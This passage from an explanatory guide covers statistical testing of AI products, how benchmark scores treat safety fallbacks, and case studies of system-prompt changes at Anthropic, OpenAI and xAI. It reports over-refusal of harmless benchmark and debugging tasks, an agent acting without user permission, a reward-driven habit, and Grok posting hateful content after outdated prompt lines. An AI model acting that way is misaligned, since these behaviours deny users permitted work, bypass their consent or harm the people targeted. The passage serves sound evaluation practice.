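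Some of this benefit may come from shorter output, because the researchers measured variation in tokens and short replies have less room to vary. They also used only one small model for this comparison and did not check whether a steadier length meant better code. Even with a fixed system prompt, length can vary widely. In six examples that the researchers ran 100 times each, the longest reply was two to four times the median length. A developer who measures cost or delay from one run per request could badly underestimate the worst cases.

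### How many tests a small loss needs

Suppose the old version of a product completes 70% of tasks and a new version completes 67%. That is about the size of the loss that a change to Claude Code's system prompt caused in April 2026. If each version gets its own random sample, the number of tasks needed per version is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

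Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of this size (80% power). For a fall from 70% to 67%, the formula gives about 3,760 tasks per version. For a fall from 70% to 60%, it gives about 350.

With 300 tasks per version, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 percentage points. This is larger than the loss, so the new version could easily look better than the old one by luck.

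Running both versions on the same tasks can greatly reduce the number needed. Many tasks are so easy that both versions succeed, or so hard that both fail, and these tasks say nothing about which version is better. With separate samples, one version may get more of the hard tasks by chance. With shared tasks, this cannot happen, and only the tasks on which the versions differ affect the comparison. The table shows how many shared tasks would be enough to detect the same three-point loss:

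| Only the old version succeeds | Only the new version succeeds | Shared tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | about 430 |
| 6% | 3% | about 780 |
| 11.5% | 8.5% | about 1,740 |
| 23.1% | 20.1% | about 3,770 |

The last row shows the case where the two versions' results on each task are unrelated, so testing both on the same tasks saves nothing. A small edit to a prompt usually leaves most results unchanged, so the first two rows are more realistic. The developer can estimate how often the versions disagree from a pilot of about 100 tasks.

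Repeated runs do not replace different tasks. Running 376 tasks ten times each gives 3,760 results, but a product that fails on one kind of request may fail all ten times, so the analysis should average the runs for each task before comparing the versions. Repetition gives a better estimate of how the product does on those tasks, but it does not show whether those tasks represent what users ask.

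Measuring a low refusal rate requires a large sample. If a product refuses none of 300 harmless requests, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless requests with no refusals.

### What Fable 5's benchmark scores measure

Claude Fable 5 sends some requests to another model for safety reasons, so its scores depend on the safeguards as well as the model. Anthropic also offers the same model to approved partners with the relevant safeguards lifted, under the name Mythos 5. Anthropic's system card compares them:

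| Benchmark | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Fable 5, with fallback to Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

On the first two benchmarks, the safeguards barely lowered the scores. On Terminal-Bench, they diverted 20.9% of the trials, and the score was 3.7 points lower. If they did not affect the other trials, the average score on the diverted trials fell by about 18 points (3.7 divided by 0.209). The benchmark has only 89 tasks, with five attempts at each, so chance could explain some of the difference. Anthropic gave no separate Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, which requires a model to rebuild a program from its compiled version, because the cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of task.

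The cost is harder to estimate without a version that has the safeguards off. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of long professional tasks, developed with more than 250 industry experts. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, 17.6% of those the safeguards diverted, and 22.0% overall. If *d* is the share of diverted tasks, then:

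22.8(1 − *d*) + 17.6*d* = 22.0

This gives *d* = 0.8 / 5.2, or about 15%. The same article reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, but a refusal rate that high would have made the overall score 21.0%. The gap is too large to come from rounding, so the 35% figure may refer to something else, such as refusals in a different set of runs.

The safeguards mostly diverted science questions, which may be easier or harder than the other tasks, so the 5.2-point difference in pass rate between diverted and undiverted tasks does not measure the effect of the fallback. If Fable 5 would have passed 17.6% of the diverted tasks without safeguards, the fallback had no net effect on the pass rate. If it would have passed 25%, the fallback lowered the pass rate by 7.4 points on those tasks and by about 1.1 points overall.

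GPT-5.5's scores provide a rough check on whether the diverted tasks were harder. It passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 completed without the fallback and 24.0% overall, which implies about 25% on the diverted ones. Those tasks were apparently no harder for GPT-5.5, so the fallback probably lowered Fable 5's score. However, different tasks can be hard for different models, and the sample may be small. Snorkel AI, which helped to fund the benchmark, lists 122 reference tasks for version 1.1, and the safeguards would have diverted only about 19 tasks from a set of that size.

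How a benchmark scores refused questions can affect the result more than the choice of model. *Claude Fable 5* (Vals AI, 2026) reports an accuracy of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting each refusal as a failure lowered the score to 55.56% and the model's rank from second to 94th. The 37.6-point difference is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, so Fable 5 refused at least that share. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own test, so a product that fell back to Opus 4.8 would have lost very little accuracy.

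| How the tester counts a blocked request | What the score describes |
|---|---|
| Uses the fallback model's answer | A product with the fallback turned on |
| Counts it as a failure | A product without a fallback |
| Leaves the task out | The main model on tasks that the safeguards allow |

All three scores are useful if the tester labels them. The third is the easiest to misread because leaving out blocked tasks changes the benchmark. Comparing it with other models' scores is fair only if those scores cover the same remaining tasks.

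Vals AI now publishes some scores both with and without counting fallbacks as failures. *Claude Fable 5.1* (Vals AI, 2026) reports a Terminal-Bench score of 85.02% on 267 tasks, which falls to 79.03% when the 23 tasks that used a fallback are counted as failures. The difference is 16 tasks, so the product succeeded on 16 of the 23. For Opus 5, Vals AI (2026) found that the same change lowered the score by 3.4 points on Terminal-Bench but only 0.01 points on MMLU Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge.

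A score also goes out of date when the provider changes a safeguard. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares Fable 5 at launch with the version Anthropic released after the suspension, which had a new cybersecurity classifier. The model's score on Mercor's software benchmark fell by about ten points, to 54.8%. Nearly all the loss was in diagnosing faults from logs and similar records, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score for building connections between systems fell by only two points.

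Mercor blames the new classifier for flagging harmless debugging work. That fits the pattern, although other changes between the two releases could also explain it. On 480 professional-services tasks, the score fell only from 43.6% to 43.3%. But if each release had been run once on its own separate sample of 480 tasks, a loss would have had to be about nine points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Using the same tasks for both releases and repeating the runs would make the test more sensitive, but it could still have missed a small loss.

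### Testing with safeguards on or off

Testing a product with its safeguards turned on measures what users get, including false positives, weaker fallback answers and tasks that stop partway through. Release decisions should be based on these results rather than on scores with the safeguards off, because customers cannot use the product in that form.

Testing with the safeguards off helps find the cause of a problem. If the assistant completes 80% of tasks with its classifier on and 90% with it off, changing the classifier will probably help more than rewriting the prompt. If both scores are 80%, the fault is more likely elsewhere. These tests also show what an attacker could get by bypassing the safeguards. For this reason, Anthropic used a version without safeguards against harmful requests for much of its testing on biological and chemical weapons. For other evaluations, the company chose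 between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 according to the purpose and stated which one it had used.

Product developers usually cannot turn off the model provider's safeguards, but they can turn off their own in a closed test environment. Running the same tasks with and without the product's safeguards is an ablation that measures their effect. Developers can then sort the remaining failures by recorded cause, including any blocks by the provider.

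The rules that come with a safeguard can also prevent an evaluation. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let the company keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests for this reason. A company with confidential test cases may face the same choice.

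### Tests built from production traffic

Past conversations are the best source of realistic requests. CursorBench, a coding benchmark from the company that makes the Cursor editor, uses tasks from the company's internal work and outside traffic, and runs them in the same agent harness as the product. Fable 5 scored 72.9% on it, compared with 64.3% for GPT-5.5. For someone choosing a model for Cursor, these scores are more informative than scores from a different harness, though they may not apply to another editor.

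Anthropic also studied real conversations in A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users. Before releasing Fable 5, it used an automated tool called Clio to grade 40,000 conversations per model in its chat product and another 40,000 per model in Claude Code. Anthropic graded the emotional tone of the model's replies for its work on model welfare, but the results also reveal some failures. In the chat product, 2.1% of conversations had a negative tone, and ignored instructions accounted for 9.8% of these, or about 0.2% of all conversations. In Claude Code, the most common cause of a negative tone was the model acting without the user's permission.

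The 0.2% doesn't measure how often the model ignores instructions, because many such failures go unnoticed or leave the tone unchanged. A developer could use the same method with graders that look directly for broken rules, wrong answers and refusals of harmless requests, and have people check a sample of the grades. Clio protects privacy by hiding groups of conversations below a minimum size, which can also hide rare failures, so developers still need specific tests for those that are serious.

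Before running an A/B test, a developer can replay old conversations, which is safer because no customer sees a bad answer. The developer removes personal details, gives the new version everything up to and including a user's message, and grades its next reply. For an agent, the developer also has to restore the files and tools as they were at the time. Both versions receive the same requests, but the earlier replies came from the old version, so a replay cannot show how a whole conversation would have gone with the new one. A small A/B test can then check complete conversations.

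Old traffic is also biased. If the product used to refuse most virology questions, virologists may have stopped asking them or left, and a random sample of recent conversations would make the problem look rare. The developer should add requests from complaints, refusal logs and people who work in the affected fields. Keeping some conversations out of development also helps. If the team keeps editing the prompt until it passes the same 500 requests, it can only tell whether the product has improved by testing new ones.

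## Changing a system prompt that is already in use

Companies revise their system prompts with almost every new model, and even a small edit can make a working product worse, as happened to Claude Code in April 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* is Anthropic's account of how it introduced the fault, failed to notice it and removed it.

### The length limit in Claude Code

Opus 4.7 tended to write more than the model before it, which helped on hard problems but used more output tokens. Anthropic tried to shorten the output in several ways, including a new line in Claude Code's system prompt. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

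Anthropic tested a new line in its system prompt for several weeks and found no drop on the evaluations it ran. It released the line on 16 April, together with Opus 4.7. Later, while investigating complaints from users, it removed individual lines from the prompt and tested the effect on a wider range of tasks. On one evaluation, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each did 3% worse with the line in place, and Anthropic deleted it on 20 April.

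Anthropic did not name that evaluation or give its size, and the 3% drop could be in percentage points or relative to the earlier score. One bad result among many evaluations can be due to chance, although a drop in two models makes that less likely. Anthropic also says the line caused harm "in combination with other prompt changes", which it does not identify.

It also does not explain why a limit on words would produce worse code. One possible reason is that an agent uses the text between tool calls to plan its next step or check the last one, and 25 words leave little room for either. The exception for tasks that need more detail applied only to the final reply.

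Anthropic's tests missed the problem mainly because they covered too little. Many employees were also using internal builds of Claude Code instead of the version that customers had. Complaints from customers were hard to interpret because Anthropic had made two other harmful changes that spring:

| Change | In use | Models affected | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent work |
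| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic fixed the first two before the length limits reached customers, but both overlapped with the weeks of internal testing, so they could have affected those tests. Anthropic does not say whether they did. After six weeks of complaints, new ones could also easily have seemed like a continuation of the earlier ones.

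Two unrelated experiments hid the bug that deleted the model's reasoning. One changed how internal servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic added the limit to the prompt on the same day it released a new model, which made the limit's effect harder to trace. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, considers changing the model and the prompt together the riskiest kind of update. It recommends testing the new model with the existing prompt before changing the prompt. Anthropic had written the limit with Opus 4.7 in mind but also applied it to two older models.

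After the incident, Anthropic announced several controls:

- a broad set of evaluations, run on each model, for every change to Claude Code's system prompt;
- continued ablations to measure the effect of each line;
- new tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit;
- guidance that a change meant for one model should apply only to that model;
- a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release for any change that might make the model less capable;
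- more employees using exactly the same build as the public.

Anthropic did not promise to announce every prompt change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who wanted this, because published benchmark results may depend on a prompt that Anthropic has since replaced. InfoQ also reports a user's claim that instructions to be brief remained after 20 April. The user quoted the phrase "short and concise", which differs from the word limits, so Anthropic may well have removed the line containing those limits but left other instructions with a similar aim.

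### Removing most of the prompt

In July 2026, Anthropic announced a much larger change. It had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Much of the removed text had a replacement:

| Removed | Replacement | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules, such as writing no comments by default | General guidance, such as matching the surrounding code | The rules were wrong for some requests, and newer models have better judgement |
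| Examples of how to use tools | Tools whose settings make their use clear, such as a to-do list with three possible statuses | Examples narrowed what the model tried |
| Detailed instructions on reviewing and checking code | Optional files that the model loads when it needs them | Many requests did not need the instructions |
| Repeated instructions about tools | A single set in each tool's description | Only earlier models sometimes needed the repetition |

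In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Thariq Shihipar said that Claude reacts strongly to instructions beginning "do not", and that these confuse it when they conflict with a later request from the user. Cat Wu described looking for instructions that were right about 90% of the time but were sent with every request. One told Claude always to verify changes to a user interface, so it applied even when the user wanted a quick correction to a few words. The team limited the rule to larger changes, though Wu doubted that the new wording was good either, because it left "large" undefined.

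The result shows that Claude Code's newest models did not need most of that prompt on Anthropic's coding tests. Several things limit what other developers can infer from it.

Anthropic chose the evaluations itself and published neither their size nor the scores, so "no measurable loss" doesn't rule out a loss too small for the tests to detect. In April, the company also found no loss before releasing the length limits, but then found one with a broader set of tests. It has since promised broader tests, which makes the July result more credible, but Wu told Willison that the team still lacks "complete confidence" in its prompt changes.

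Coding tests also miss much of what users care about. Wu gave the example of an agent that finishes two parts of a five-part job, perhaps with perfect code, and then asks whether to continue. The team is building separate tests for such behaviour, but these do not yet cover everything.

Even within coding, the average score can stay the same because gains and losses cancel out. If deleting one group of rules raises the score by two points and deleting another lowers it by two, the developer would do better to restore only the second group.

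Some instructions also moved to other places, so the 80% figure overstates how much guidance the model lost. Only the most capable models get the short prompt. Older ones still get the full text, and each model now has its own version. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports Shihipar's account that early models had short prompts, later ones had longer prompts because they understood them better, and the newest need less again. The best length could increase again.

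One outside company, the cloud provider Upsun, has repeated the experiment. Upsun's *Prompts are the new legacy code* describes how the company removed about 80% of the prompt for its code-review agent, which it tested on Opus 5. In its tests, quality stayed the same, the cost of a review more than halved, and reviews took about 25% less time. However, Upsun also replaced four overlapping reviewers with one, which probably accounts for much of the saving.

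The test set had only 25 handwritten cases. If the shorter prompt failed on 3% of the reviews that the old prompt got right, a random set of 25 cases would miss all of these failures 47% of the time (0.97²⁵). Upsun also dropped five cases that the old prompt had passed and the new one failed, because it concluded that the old prompt passed them only by containing a phrase that matched them. That is a fair reason to drop a test, but dropping cases that the new prompt fails also raises its score. A new set of reviews would show whether the quality had stayed the same.

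Upsun's account shows how old rules can cause new faults. Another of its agents found a performance problem but did not report it because of a narrow rule that someone had added for an unrelated case and never removed.

More instructions can still help weaker models, depending on their content. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested several prompts on two small open models, with 30 cases per task. A more exact description of the required output improved data extraction for both models. On a task that required answers with citations, adding generic rules to the user's message reduced the number of cases one model passed from 26 to 9. Developers should therefore decide which lines to keep by testing them on the product's own tasks, rather than by aiming for a certain length.

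### The goblins in Codex

Some instructions belong in a prompt only while a particular model needs them. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI's Codex prompt for GPT-5.5 included an instruction never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless clearly relevant to the request.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training. ChatGPT had offered a "Nerdy" personality, and a reward meant to encourage its playful style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the product. The habit also spread to answers without the personality, partly because OpenAI further trained its models on text they had written.

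OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so it added the line to the Codex prompt as a patch. The line suppresses a habit in one model without removing its cause, like the rule against "honestly" that Breunig calls a hot fix. When a later model no longer has the habit, the line takes up space in the prompt and may make the model avoid a useful word.

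OpenAI also published a command that deletes the line from a user's copy of the prompt and starts Codex without it. Any user can therefore compare Codex with and without the line to see whether it still matters. OpenAI has not published such a comparison, so the line's effect on coding is unknown.

### Old instructions in Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, traced a far more serious failure to instructions that should no longer have been in use. On 8 July 2025, its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other code had added a set of outdated instructions to Grok's input. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot.

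xAI ran ablations and blamed three lines. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, the lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to repeat hateful views from earlier in a thread. An instruction to match someone's tone is harmless in most conversations, so a test with ordinary posts could easily have missed the danger.

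Outsiders cannot fully check this account. Willison pointed out in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that the line about political correctness was missing from the prompts xAI had published. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the company had changed the public prompt a few days earlier, telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Willison at first suspected that change. xAI has not released its ablation results, so outsiders cannot compare the two explanations.

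The prompt is also unlikely to be the whole cause. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small prompt change does not push other companies' models into such behaviour. On this view, the lines exposed a weakness that xAI's training had left in the model. Deleting them removes one trigger, but another instruction or a hostile user might still cause the same failure.

xAI said that it had removed the outdated code and reorganised the system, and it published the new prompt. A reviewer who read only the published prompt before the incident would have found nothing wrong with the three lines, because they were not there. A safety check has to cover the text that the harness actually sends.

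### Removing one line at a time

In a line-by-line ablation, a developer tests the full prompt, removes one line, runs the same tests again and puts the line back before removing the next. A line's effect is the score with it minus the score without it. A 40-line prompt requires testing 41 versions, including the full one.

This measures each line in the presence of all the others, and that can mislead. Suppose the shop's assistant has two pairs of lines. The first pair limits replies to 50 words and requires the assistant, when it declines a return, to explain every exception that might apply. The second pair gives the same rule about checking the purchase date in two different wordings. The table shows invented success rates for requests about returns:

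| Lines in the prompt | Short replies and full explanations | The date rule, worded twice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 70% |
| First only | 90% | 90% |
| Second only | 90% | 90% |
| Both | 80% | 90% |

Neither the word limit nor the explanation rule lowers the success rate on its own. Together they lower it by ten points, because the assistant leaves out exceptions to stay within 50 words. A developer who tests each line in a prompt that lacks the other will miss this. Removing one line at a time from the finished prompt reveals the problem, but it makes both lines seem to be at fault when the developer needs to change only one.

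The ablation is misleading for the date rule. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so both look useless, but deleting both lowers the success rate by 20 points.

The same problem appears in a formal measure of how much a piece of text influences a model's output. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, define the contribution of a piece *C* as *I*(*C*; *T* | the rest), the information that *C* gives about the output *T* when the rest of the input is known. If the input contains two exact copies of a piece, each copy's contribution is zero. The measure was designed this way so that repeating a statement does not make it seem more important, but it means a zero shows only that the developer can delete one copy. In the experiments of *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026), the first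 copy of an instruction produced most of the gain, and a second raised one measure of compliance only from 73.4% to 74.8%.

Instructions can also cancel each other's benefits when combined. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested five OpenAI models on 164 programming problems under 27 prompts, which combined three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. GPT-4o mini solved 73.8% of the problems with none of these additions and 79.3% when it had to answer in JSON. Adding up the separate effects of JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency gave a prediction of 85.4% for all three together, but the model solved only 73.2%.

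The combined prompt did about as well as the plain one, so the 12.2-point gap that the researchers describe as degradation is a loss of the gains expected from the separate tests. Such gains may fail to add up simply because two additions help with the same problems. The newer GPT-4.1 models showed no consistent gap, and all five models are now old, so the size of the effect may not apply to current products.

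A more complete experiment suggests that removing one part at a time is still a good start. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five parts of an agent: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. For a small Llama model answering questions that needed several facts, a formula that added up the effect of each part explained 92% of the variation in scores. The full agent solved 24% of mathematics problems, and removing only the planning instructions raised this to 42%.

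However, some parts helped in one combination and did harm in another. Results also changed with the model. Asking the small Llama model to reflect on its work lowered its score when it already had tools, but the same addition raised the score of a larger one. With Claude Haiku 4.5, every combination Liu reports scored almost the same.

Testing every pair of lines is rarely practical. A 40-line prompt has 780 pairs, and detecting a three-point loss can require about 430 shared tasks, so removing each pair would take about 335,000 runs. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, an average of 39 pairs would appear to matter even if none did. Even removing the 40 lines one at a time would give two false alarms on average, so a developer should repeat any surprising result on new tasks.

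Conventional software testing has a method that needs fewer versions. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that most software failures depend on only one or two factors. Testers can therefore choose a small set of versions in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. For 40 lines that are either present or absent, nine versions are enough. This works well for obvious failures, such as invalid output, but less well for a three-point loss in quality. Each version would also lack many lines that the product needs.

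A developer can instead group the lines by subject and remove one group at a time. Removing everything about purchase dates would expose the duplicate rule in the example. The developer can then test only pairs of lines within the groups that matter and pairs that are likely to conflict, such as limits on length and requests for detail.

### A procedure for changing the prompt

The shop could use the following steps for every change to its assistant's prompt:

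1. **Version.** Save the complete input, including tool descriptions and injected reminders, along with the name of the model. Record who added each line, why, and when to remove it. Claude Code's system prompt has an owner who must approve every change, as Shihipar told Willison. The harness should also compare what it sends with the approved text, which could have caught Grok's outdated instructions.

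2. **Ablate.** Remove each line separately and then each group of related lines. After choosing what to delete, test the shortened prompt as a whole, because two deletions that are safe separately may not be safe together.

3. **Test on each model.** If the model is changing too, run the old and new prompts on both the old and new models. These four combinations show which change caused a loss. Report the results by type of request as well. Chishti (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, found in exploratory tests that targeted checks can reveal losses that overall scores miss. If returns make up 5% of requests and their success rate falls from 90% to 60%, the overall rate falls by only 1.5 points.

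4. **Release gradually.** Start with employees who use the public version, then give the change to a small, random share of customers. With 10,000 conversations a day, a 5% release provides 500. That is enough to notice a serious fault within hours, but confirming a fall from 70% to 67% would take about eight days at the sample size calculated earlier. The shop should decide how long to wait before it sees the first results.

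5. **Watch.** Compare customers on the new prompt with customers still on the old one during the same days, so that a change in traffic does not look like an effect of the prompt. Separate the results by model and type of request, and read the complaints. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with making its fixes possible. Automated jobs need their own checks, because nobody may read their output until a later step fails.

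6. **Revert.** Set the limits in advance, such as any unauthorised refund or a two-point rise in refusals. If the new prompt exceeds one, restore the complete earlier version immediately and look for the cause afterwards. Then add the conversations that failed to the test set before trying the change again.
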